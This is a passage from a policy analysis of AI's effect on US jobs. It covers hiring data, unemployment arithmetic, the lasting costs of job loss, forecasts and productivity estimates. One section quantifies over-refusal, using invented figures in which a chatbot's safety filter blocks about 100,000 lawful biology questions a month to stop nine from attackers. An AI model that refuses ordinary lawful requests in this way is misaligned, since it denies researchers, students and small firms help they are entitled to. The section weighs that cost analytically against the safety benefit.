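Work at the Richmond Fed supports the finding about searches but suggests that AI's role is limited. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) finds that the job-finding rate fell more for workers in highly exposed occupations. But *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) finds that less exposed workers account for roughly half of the total decline since mid-2023, and describes AI exposure as an important but not dominant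 factor. The other half isn't all due to AI, since a general slowdown would have made exposed workers' searches longer too.

The Dallas Fed found that young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the labour force, as students do when they have an offer before they graduate. Layoffs and slow searches by the unemployed mattered less. This places the problem earlier than Kaymak's account does, but in both the difficulty is getting hired.

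One study, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, did find suggestive evidence that college-educated workers in California who are exposed to AI have been laid off at higher rates, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note. The study covers only one state, but California has an unusual number of technology companies, so such an effect might well appear there first.

### What else could explain the hiring slowdown

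Researchers disagree partly because they score occupations' exposure to AI differently. Brookings points out that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on how much their workers currently use it. A clerk can therefore be among the most exposed workers in one study and the least exposed in another. The choice of score probably isn't the main reason that payroll and survey results differ, though. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth still fell by 10% to 13%.

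The interest-rate explanation has better support. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. SIEPR cites two papers that found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall between those two events. AI models could do very little office work in 2022, so it's hard to see how they could have caused a drop in hiring before most employers had heard of them.

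Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes their estimates. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software companies and banks. The more persuasive reply is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

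These arguments are compatible if different causes mattered at different times. SIEPR notes that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline for entry-level workers wasn't notable until 2024. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain much of the early slowdown, and AI could explain more of the later decline, when the models were better and more employers used them.

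Remote work is the other serious possible cause. It makes junior staff harder to train, and AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. The economists Lambert and Schindler studied job postings and online professional profiles and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll data and still found a link to AI. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work. No one has yet found a good way to separate the two causes, and they may reinforce each other, since firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt AI later.

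A general hiring freeze can also look as if it targets young workers. Suppose a firm hires ten 22-year-olds every year and nobody leaves, so it has forty workers aged 22 to 25. If it hires nobody for a year, that number falls by 25%, to thirty, while the number of workers in their forties hardly changes. If exposed occupations had a sharper freeze for any reason, their young workers would seem to have been singled out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the same gap appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where this effect should differ less between exposed and unexposed occupations.

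Some of the graduates' trouble is also much older than AI. According to Business Journal Daily, Kaymak's earlier research found that graduates' advantage in finding work over people with only a high-school education has been shrinking since about 2000.

AI has probably reduced hiring for junior office jobs since about 2024, though the reduction could be anywhere from slight to substantial. There is very little evidence that it has displaced large numbers of existing workers.

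### The 1.5 million "missing" jobs

In November 2026, a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US gave a much larger estimate. It estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019 (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*, Axios). The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers, which fits the evidence on hiring.

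The number of missing jobs depends heavily on the trend line, which reaches 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual total of about 31.9 million. If white-collar employment had been due to grow about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before, no jobs would be missing. An ageing population or lower immigration could cause a slowdown of about that size.

A comparison with other kinds of work is more convincing. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. A general shortage of workers wouldn't produce that contrast. But many white-collar employers had hired far more people than usual before then, and the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of that boom may account for part of the gap.

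So 1.5 million is a reasonable estimate of how far white-collar employment has fallen below its old path, but it is a poor measure of the jobs AI has taken. It also doesn't mean that 1.5 million people are out of work, because many of those who would have had these jobs are doing something else.

### Have the layoffs only been delayed?

Goldman Sachs economists accept that the feared wave of layoffs didn't come in 2026, but they think it's still on the way. They expect another year of little hiring and few layoffs before AI displacement has a larger effect (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

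This argument rests on past recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as secretary and machine operator, dropped during the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover afterwards. In good times, an employer may keep workers it could replace with new technology, because dismissals are unpleasant and reorganisation is a lot of work. In a recession it has to cut jobs anyway, and it can use the technology to avoid rehiring when demand returns.

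This seems plausible, and it means that low layoffs in a growing economy are only mildly reassuring about the abrupt scenario. But the current data fit the opposite view just as well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have described AI as a "normal technology", and Narayanan expects checking and supervision to grow as AI takes over the core of many jobs. If that's right, low layoffs now don't mean that job losses have merely been delayed. An analyst should ask Goldman's economists what would change their minds. It might be a recession in which jobs exposed to AI fall no faster than others, or recover just as quickly.

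If the Goldman view is correct, it will also be hard to say what caused the job losses. The abrupt scenario requires AI to cause more than half of the rise in unemployment. In a recession that began with a financial crisis, some workers would lose their jobs because of the crisis and stay unemployed because of AI.

### Can employers be believed?

When a company says it cut jobs because of AI, it may mean that software now does the work, that it expects software to do the work soon, or that it wants the money for AI chips and data centres, even though nobody has automated the jobs. Only the first clearly counts as displacement in the gradual scenario, and companies seldom make the distinction in their announcements.

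Executives also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. They may be tempted to blame AI for cuts that correct earlier over-hiring, and Brookings says they are under pressure to show that they are using AI to save money. SIEPR also reports that economists and industry leaders are sceptical, and suggests that some companies are cutting staff to pay for AI investment.

Managers have less reason to boast in confidential surveys, and they report much smaller effects there. Only 5% of firms tell the Census Bureau that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. SIEPR, which gives both figures, also cites a study in which employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs,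 because growing firms have more money to spend on software.

But statements about layoffs can also understate AI's effect, because a company that stops hiring junior analysts has no layoffs to announce. Human resources executives say that AI's effects are easier to see in merged roles and hiring that never happens than in dismissals, and the payroll and search data also suggest this.

A layoff announcement is therefore good evidence that jobs are being cut, but weak evidence of the cause. The case that AI is the cause is stronger if the company names the tasks that software has taken over, keeps producing as much as before, and doesn't refill the posts or move them abroad within a year or two. Even then, the cuts need to be compared with total layoffs to judge their scale. US employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people a month, so Meta's 8,000 layoffs in May 2026 were about 0.5%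 of a normal month's total.

### Signals of an abrupt shock

The unemployment rate would have to rise by an average of 0.25 points a month, or about 430,000 more unemployed people each month, to go from today's 4.0% to above 10% within two years. A rise of that size in a single month is close to the unemployment survey's margin of error, but three in a row would be hard to attribute to sampling error.

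By the formula for unemployment, the unemployment rate would reach 10% if the monthly separation rate rose from 1% to about 2.7%, or if the job-finding rate instead fell from 24% to 9%. In the first case, new claims for unemployment insurance would jump within weeks. They reached about 665,000 a week at the worst of the Great Recession, compared with about 200,000 now. In the second case, claims might rise very little, especially since people looking for a first job generally can't claim. A government therefore needs to watch hiring as well as layoffs.

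Figures published quickly are also less reliable, so one month's payroll number should not be the reason to start a policy. The government first reported that employers had added 29,000 jobs in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). It later raised the figure to 60,000 and then cut it to 3,000, as Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows.

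None of the national figures isolates job losses caused by AI. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt, made with the state's employment department, to track these losses through unemployment insurance claims. Claims data arrive quickly and cover people who have lost work, so a national version would fill a gap in the evidence, though it would miss people who never got hired.

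The table lists the quickest signals first. The last, long-term unemployment, is slow to show job loss because people enter the count only after about six months without work. It has been stable since August 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026).

| Signal | Latest reading | Reporting lag | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New unemployment insurance claims | 200,000 in the week to November 7; four-week average 195,000, a record low | 5 days | People seeking a first job |
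| Unemployment rate | 4.0% in November | About a week after the month ends | People who stop looking |
| Change in payroll jobs | −6,000 in November | About a week, then revisions for two months | Which workers are affected |
| Layoff rate | 1.0% of jobs in September | About five weeks | Hiring freezes |
| Hiring rate | 3.4% of jobs in September | About five weeks | Which workers are affected |
| Employment gap for workers aged 22–25 in exposed jobs | 19% in June | Six to eight weeks | Small employers |
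| Entry-level share of job postings where AI use is widespread | 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June | About five months | Jobs filled without a posting |
| Long-term unemployment rate | Stable since August 2025 | Six months of joblessness, plus about a week | Any shock in its first six months |

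## Estimating the harm from an abrupt rise in unemployment

AI has not yet caused a surge in unemployment, so economists have to use earlier episodes of job loss to estimate the harm one would do. They have followed displaced workers for decades, and simple arithmetic links the speed of job loss to the unemployment rate.

### Why speed matters

The formula for the unemployment rate is easier to work with in the notation of Mankiw's widely used textbook, where s is the monthly separation rate and f the monthly job-finding rate. Unemployment holds steady when as many people find work each month as lose or leave it. If U people are unemployed and E are employed, that means fU = sE. Since the labour force is U + E, it follows that:

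unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

| Separation rate (s) | Job-finding rate (f) | Unemployment rate | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 33% | 4.3% | 3 months |
| 1.5% | 20% | 7.0% | 5 months |
| 3% | 33% | 8.3% | 3 months |
| 3% | 20% | 13.0% | 5 months |

A job-finding rate of 20% a month would be low but not unheard of. *Job Loss, Job Finding, and Unemployment in the U.S. Economy* (Hall 2006) gives a range of 10% to 40%. In the table, the fall in f alone adds less than 3 points to the unemployment rate and the doubling of s alone adds 4, but together they add almost 9, which is more than the sum of their separate effects.

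Unemployment would also approach its new level quickly. Mukoyama and Şahin show in *Frictional labor markets* that the gap between current unemployment and that level shrinks each month to 1 − s − f of its previous size. In the worst row of the table that is 77%, so unemployment would rise from 4.3% to just under 10% in four months and to about 11% in six. If s and f then returned to normal, unemployment would fall back to 5% within another six months. How long unemployment stays high therefore depends on how long s and f stay near their worst-row values.

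If AI displaces twenty million Americans over twenty years, or about 83,000 a month, s rises from 1.5% to about 1.55% and unemployment from 4.3% to 4.5%. If AI instead displaces ten million people in two years, s rises to about 1.76% and unemployment to 5.1%. Unemployment rises more in the second case even though half as many workers lose their jobs.

The increase to 5.1% is still small because the example assumes that people keep finding jobs as quickly as before. They probably wouldn't, since many more people would be applying for the same vacancies. If f fell to 20%, unemployment would reach 8.1%. *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment* (Shimer, 2012) found that changes in job finding explain three-quarters of the swings in US unemployment since 1948. Anyone estimating the harm from AI should therefore consider where displaced people would find work at least as carefully as how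 many would be displaced.

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models what happens when displaced workers all need new jobs at once. It mainly compares two paths that differ only in speed. AI eventually does 35% of the work on both, but adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. Retraining and job placement can move at most about 2.6% of the workforce into new work each year, so faster adoption leaves more people waiting. It also sends more people into the remaining occupations at the same time, which lowers wages there, and more of them give up looking for work.

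Both paths eventually automate the same jobs, but 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slower path, compared with 26% on the faster one. In a labour force of 170 million, that would be about 4 million and 14 million people respectively.

The 2.6% limit is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real one. If the real limit were half as high, the shares leaving would be 24% and 45%. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but the queue would probably have some effect in any realistic economy.

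A small simulation, *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), produces a similar early peak by a different route. Its AI workers cost 70% of a human wage and apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment jumps by 8.3 percentage points when they arrive and peaks 9.1 points above where it would be without AI. The gap narrows to 2.9 points as firms expand and dismissed workers find new jobs, but then widens to 4.5 by the end. Even when dismissals are banned, some people miss out on jobs because AI workers fill the openings. The simulated economy starts with only 250 positions and the AI workers all become available at once, so the results aren't forecasts, but they show why an analyst should estimate the peak separately from the lasting effect.

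### What the formula leaves out

If a displaced clerk gives up searching, she leaves both U and the labour force, so the formula's unemployment rate falls. The formula also leaves out school-leavers who start looking for a first job, and it does not account for people who find work at much lower pay.

The omission could be large. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 survey, economists and other groups forecast what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the economists expected unemployment to rise only from 4% to 6% by 2030, but labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) to fall from 62.6% to 59%.

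Together, those forecasts imply that the share of adults with a job would fall from about 60.1% to 55.5%, a difference of nearly 13 million people. Ageing would account for part of the fall. The abrupt scenario would still not have happened, because it requires unemployment above 10%. A government that planned only for unemployment above that level could miss most of the harm.

The formula also treats every unemployed person as equally likely to find work. But a translator may search for much longer if the occupation is shrinking than if their employer went bankrupt. Two economies with the same unemployment rate can therefore differ greatly in long-term hardship.

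### What displaced workers lose

Most people who lose a job find another, but many never earn as much again. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) established this in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, using records from 1974 to 1986 for 5% of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers. They studied people who left an employer between 1980 and 1986 after at least six years there. To find those who had probably been laid off, they looked at firms whose employment had fallen more than 30% below its peak in the late 1970s. They then compared the leavers' earnings with those of similar workers who had kept their jobs.

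The displaced workers' long-term earnings losses averaged 25% a year. Their pay had begun to fall before they left, and even those who found work at similar firms lost a lot. The sample excludes anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages in Pennsylvania, which removes people who retired or moved away but also some of the worst-affected workers.

Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a job. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek) found initial earnings losses of more than 30% in Connecticut, falling to at most 15% after six years.

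For a national estimate, the best source is Davis and von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011). It uses Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men aged 50 or under who lost their jobs in a mass layoff after at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. It adds up the earnings lost over twenty years, discounted at 5% a year, and compares the total with each man's annual earnings before the layoff.

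Men displaced when national unemployment was below 6% lost 1.4 years of earnings on average, and those displaced when it was 8% or more lost 2.8 years. For a million workers who each earn $60,000, 1.4 years comes to $84 billion and 2.8 years to $168 billion. The more detailed results give:

| National unemployment when the job was lost | Years of earnings lost | Cost for one million workers on $60,000 |
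|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $64 billion |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | $94 billion |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | $95 billion |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | $124 billion |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $169 billion |

The 1.4 figure is an average of the first two rows, weighted by how often each occurred. Unemployment is now 4.0%, so the first row better fits the gradual scenario, in which AI displaces a million workers over four years. The 2.8 figure is less reliable than it looks, because unemployment was that high in only about two of the 26 years in which the men lost their jobs, all in the early 1980s.

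These multiples may be too high for job losses caused by AI. The men in the study had steady jobs at larger firms and made up only about a third of male workers their age in the industries covered. People who have been in a job for less time usually lose less. The estimated losses also fall by about a quarter when the comparison group includes workers who left their firms for other reasons.

Other evidence suggests the multiples could be too low. Davis and von Wachter found that displaced workers earned significantly more if they quickly found a stable job in their old industry, which would be hard if AI had taken over the same work at every firm. Young men also did worst in recessions, when those aged 21 to 30 with three years in the job lost 4.0 years of earnings, though partly because they had earned less to begin with.

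In the abrupt scenario, more people lose their jobs and each loses more earnings. If AI displaces five million workers, roughly half of the additional unemployment, and each loses 2.8 years of earnings, the total loss is $840 billion. That is about thirteen times the $64 billion for the gradual scenario, although only five times as many people are displaced. Each percentage point of probability that this happens by the end of 2031 adds $8.4 billion to the expected harm.

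Even the $840 billion figure leaves out losses to workers who lose their jobs for ordinary reasons during the same slump. A cook whose restaurant closes, for example, would take longer to find work because so many other people were looking. In Levy Yeyati's model, displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower path costs that worker 1.22 years of average earnings and costs everyone else looking for work another 1.29 years. An employer deciding when to install the software has no reason to consider that second cost.

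### Deaths after job loss

Job loss can also shorten lives. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania records to Social Security's death records up to 2006. It compared men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, after working for one employer from 1974 to 1979, with similar men who did not.

The displaced men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than normal in the year after they lost their jobs. If 3 in 1,000 would ordinarily have died that year, between 4.5 and 6 did. The effect shrank quickly, but after twenty years their death rate was still 10% to 15% higher. A man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy if that increase lasted for the rest of his life.

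Job loss likely had a causal effect on these men. Firms might have picked unhealthy workers to lay off, but comparing everyone at shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with workers elsewhere gave similar results.

It is much harder to say how far the result applies to anyone else. Sullivan and von Wachter warn that it may overstate the average effect because the recession was severe in Pennsylvania. They found little effect on men who were close to retirement. Studies in Europe, where people don't lose their health insurance with their job, have mixed results. One found higher mortality for up to four years in Sweden, while another found no such effect in Finland.

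If a million 40-year-olds each lost 1.0 to 1.5 years of life, the total loss would equal roughly 25,000 to 40,000 deaths at that age. If the true average effect were a tenth as large, it would still equal at least 2,500 deaths. Although no one can identify which individuals died because of job loss, an analyst who counts lives lost to terrorism but only wages lost to unemployment will underrate the harm from unemployment.

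Mortality in the whole population tends to fall in recessions, even though losing a job can harm a worker's health. Sullivan and von Wachter explain that an average worker in a recession may gain some free time without losing much lifetime income, whereas a worker who loses a long-held job takes a lasting pay cut.

### What happened where Chinese imports arrived

Studies of individual workers can't show what happens to a town when many people there lose their jobs at once. The best evidence comes from the rapid growth of Chinese exports after 1990. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007. Places that made furniture, clothes or toys faced a great deal of Chinese competition, while others faced hardly any. To separate the effect of this competition from changes in American demand, they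 used China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict each area's exposure to Chinese imports.

For every additional $1,000 of imports from China per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and the share with any job fell by about 0.77. Only 0.22 points of the fall in overall employment were people who became unemployed, and the other 0.55 were people who left the labour force. Disability and other benefit payments also rose. Chinese competition accounted for an estimated quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment over the period. A follow-up study found that the hardest-hit places still had fewer jobs in 2019, almost a decade after import growth had levelled off.

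The study is strong evidence against assuming that displaced workers will simply move to where the jobs are. It also gives real-world support to the worry that unemployment figures miss most of the damage. But comparing places can't measure the national loss, because the comparison leaves out gains that all of them shared, such as cheaper goods.

AI might also affect places differently than factory job losses did. Office workers are more likely to live in large cities with many kinds of employer, which should help them. But an unemployed furniture maker could in principle move to a city where business was good, whereas moving won't help office workers much if AI takes over the same tasks in every city at once.

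### Lost earnings are not lost output

The displaced workers lose the $84 billion, but the economy doesn't produce $84 billion less, because software now does their work. An insurer that replaces a clerk with software still sends its customers letters, whereas a factory closed by a flood stops both paying wages and making goods.

Suppose the clerk earned $60,000 for work worth $60,000, and the software does the same work for $10,000. If she is out of work for a year, she loses $60,000, but the economy loses only the $10,000 spent on the software. If she finds a job at $45,000 and produces that much, she is $15,000 worse off, while the economy is $35,000 better off. The gain goes to the insurer's owners or customers, and she may get none of it.

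Some of the earnings that displaced workers lose do not reflect lost output. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that the losses came largely from something about workers' relationship with their old employer that they couldn't identify. If the firm had paid workers more than they could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union, someone else gains the premium they lose. If the workers had skills that were useful only at that firm, the economy also loses the output those skills produced.

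Output can also fall by more than the displaced workers' earnings. People without wages spend less, so shops and restaurants cut staff, and those workers produce nothing either. This is much more likely in an abrupt shock, when many households cut spending at the same time.

Levy Yeyati calculates output and welfare separately. If only market output counts, AI would have to raise productivity by 12.0% to make up for the costs of the faster path. The welfare calculation also counts time outside work, valued at 58% of earnings, because people who retire early get some benefit from it. This lowers the required gain to 7.2%. Of two estimates of AI's productivity gain based on OECD figures, 4.1% and 9.4%, only the higher meets the welfare threshold, and neither meets the output threshold. These calculations give no extra weight to displaced workers, although losing a year's pay usually hurts one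 household more than the same sum helps thousands of shareholders who split it.

Lost earnings are the right starting point for estimating the harm to workers when comparing sudden job loss with terrorist attacks. Presenting them as the cost to the country is misleading because it ignores gains to others.

### Forecasts of AI-driven unemployment

In the best-known warning, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%, as the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei* (2026). In a June 2026 policy essay, he added that large and lasting job losses may be inherent in a technology that reproduces human cognitive abilities so broadly.

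Under the formula, with separations still at 1.5% a month, unemployment would reach 20% only if the job-finding rate fell to 6%, which is below Hall's range. If separations doubled, a job-finding rate of 12% would be enough. The lower end of Amodei's range would match the peak of the Great Recession, but the upper end would be far above any rate since the Depression.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Despite the headline, McCrory's statement is compatible with Amodei's, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the next few years.

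Many economists expect a lot of disruption without lasting mass unemployment. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Berger (2026) is "reasonably confident" that AI won't cause unemployment on the scale of 2009–13 that lasts longer than it did then. Berger expects a series of transitions staggered across occupations over years or decades, some of them fast and very unpleasant for the people involved.

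Berger's main argument is that forecasts combining very fast growth with mass unemployment rarely explain who will buy the additional output, or what people will spend their money on once AI has made many things cheap. If they spend it on things that need human workers, those workers will have jobs. Berger also points out that software developers' share of US employment rose over the past year, although AI has changed their work more than almost anyone else's.

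The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) notes that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented, which is a reason to doubt that it will happen. But unemployment doesn't have to stay high to meet the definition of the abrupt scenario. Berger's forecast allows for a spike to 11% that is over in eighteen months, and that would qualify.

Economists in the March survey put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Under rapid progress, the pessimistic end of their range (the 10th percentile) has labour force participation at 54.7% in 2030, as HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports. If the 10th percentile represents a 10% chance of participation that low or lower, the chance of a fall at least that large through rapid progress is about 1.4% (14%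 × 10%). The fall would take about 22 million people out of the labour force, so even a 1.4% chance is a serious risk. The economists answered before most of this year's advances in AI, and might give rapid progress a higher probability today.

Some forecasters expect full automation to take longer. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040. Erdil has argued in earlier work that AI still lacks many abilities that ordinary jobs require, and that gaining them will take far more computing power and data as well as clever research.

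That date is late only by the standards of the AI industry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a large survey of AI experts, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Either the experts expect employers to take about seventy years to adopt such machines fully, or they didn't check that their two answers were consistent.

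Neither date is much help in forecasting 2027 to 2031. Unemployment could pass 10% long before AI can do every job, because that would require only about another 6% of the labour force to be out of work at once. Someone who agrees with Erdil can still reasonably worry about the abrupt scenario.

### Will new work stay human?

In the March survey, the experts' forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. The crucial assumption is about whether new tasks for people will appear faster than AI learns to do them.

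New tasks have kept people employed before. Autor and colleagues have estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Machines took over much work in those 78 years, but the machine that replaced a typist couldn't also design websites, so for decades only people could do the new jobs.

How long people keep new kinds of jobs matters as much as how many new ones appear. Suppose that each year the economy creates new kinds of work for 2% of the workforce. If people do each kind for twenty years before a machine takes it over, new work employs 40% of the workforce at any time. If AI takes it over after two years, new work employs only 4%.

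In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) assumes that AI and robots will eventually be able to do any cognitive or physical task, "if we let them". On that assumption, some human work survives only for a while, because of unwritten know-how, customers' trust or legal requirements. Other work might last because people want a human to do it, as in sport, religion, the arts and personal care. Korinek also lists overseeing AI as work that might last. It is still an open question whether these activities could employ most adults at decent wages.

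Berger's argument applies if AI remains bad at many things for a long time, and Amodei's applies if AI learns new jobs almost as soon as they exist. The rise in software developers' employment is modest evidence for Berger's argument, because it shows that demand can grow even where AI does much of the work. The evidence would be stronger if the new developers were doing work that AI still couldn't do a year later.

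Even if enough new work eventually appears, it may not appear in time. An unemployed clerk can't apply this year for a job that won't exist until 2035. The optimists could therefore be right about employment in 2040, and unemployment could still pass 10% before the end of 2031.

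## Counting the benefits that a measure would give up

Most measures against either harm also prevent some good, and this loss counts against them. The loss includes only the benefits that the particular measure gives up. When a city closes one bridge for repairs, drivers lose the extra time they spend going round, not the value of the whole road network. Similarly, a rule that delays one AI model doesn't give up the total value of AI, though opponents of such rules often argue as if it did.

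### What safeguards cost lawful users

Refusing to help someone plan a bombing gives up very little benefit, because hardly anyone has a lawful use for a working plan. Refusals give up more in dual-use fields, where lawful and unlawful users need the same information. A vaccine developer and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions about a pathogen. In computer security, a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it both have to find it first.

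Even an accurate filter will mostly block lawful users, because so few people intend harm. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 million biology questions a month and ten come from would-be attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of the would-be attackers' questions and 1% of the rest would block nine questions from would-be attackers and about 100,000 from lawful users.

That may still be worthwhile. If each harmless refusal wastes $5 of someone's time, the cost is $6 million a year. If one in a thousand also delays a laboratory's work at a cost of $10,000, that adds $12 million. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year to run then costs $23 million in total. If it stops a tenth of attacks that kill 10,000 people, it breaks even when such an attack would otherwise happen about once every 600 years, compared with once every 2,700 years if only the running cost is counted.

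These figures are invented, but a company could estimate the real ones by asking biologists to review a random sample of its refusals. It can also reduce the lost benefits by giving vetted users a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The remaining losses then fall mainly on people who can't easily get approval, such as students and very small firms.

### What slowing automation gives up

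Safeguards can separate most of the dangerous uses from useful ones, but a rule against replacing workers gives up the productivity gain. In the earlier example, software costing $10,000 a year replaced a clerk who cost $60,000, and the economy gained $35,000 a year if she went straight into a $45,000 job. A rule that kept her at the insurer for another year would give up that $35,000.

If she would have spent the whole year unemployed, the rule instead saves the economy the $10,000 that the insurer would have spent on software. The rule breaks even if her search would have lasted a little over nine months. Slowing automation therefore costs much less in a slump than when jobs are plentiful. A permanent ban would keep giving up the saving from the software even after the clerk would have found another job.

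### What workplace experiments found

Experiments give the most direct evidence of how much AI helps people work. In the studies that SIEPR reviewed, an AI assistant raised productivity at a large call centre by 15%. Novices and less skilled staff resolved about 30% more issues an hour, while the best agents gained nothing and their answers got slightly worse. Programmers finished a set task 56% faster with an AI coding tool, but a study of programmers at several firms found smaller gains of 10% to 30%. AI also sped up legal drafting and, slightly, doctors' note-taking.

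Some people did worse with AI. SIEPR describes an experiment in Kenya in which weaker entrepreneurs followed generic advice that didn't suit their businesses, and their revenues and profits fell. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues at the evaluation group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well. Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on workers' own estimates of the time they save.

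A large gain on one task can also produce only a small gain for the firm. A programmer who spends half the day writing code, and now does it twice as fast, saves at most a quarter of the day. She saves less if she has to wait for a colleague to review the extra code. Humlum and Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI. Among those whose employers provided chatbots and training, 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. But two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

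### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists usually forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimates it by multiplying four numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula and get a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their assumptions side by side:

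| Assumption | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of the work | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product) | 0.66% | 6.8% |

None of the assumptions differs by more than a factor of three, so the tenfold gap comes from several moderate disagreements in the same direction. In June 2026, Acemoglu still put the gain at only about 0.55% over the next decade and argued that very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But his published inputs date from 2024, and AI models have become much more capable since. The Congressional Budget Office is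 also cautious, expecting AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2036, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), describes much larger gains. It presents three scenarios without giving them probabilities. By 2030, GDP is higher than it would be without AI by 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows 15% a year.

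Economists in the March 2026 survey expected far less growth even if AI advanced rapidly. Their median forecast for 2025–2029 was 3.3% a year with rapid progress, compared with 2.5% overall. The main reason they gave was slow adoption. Electricity and personal computers, for example, took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Growth also depends on whether AI can speed up innovation. Korinek and colleagues expect this to add less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still needs physical work such as experiments. Models that leave out this bottleneck can produce explosive growth.

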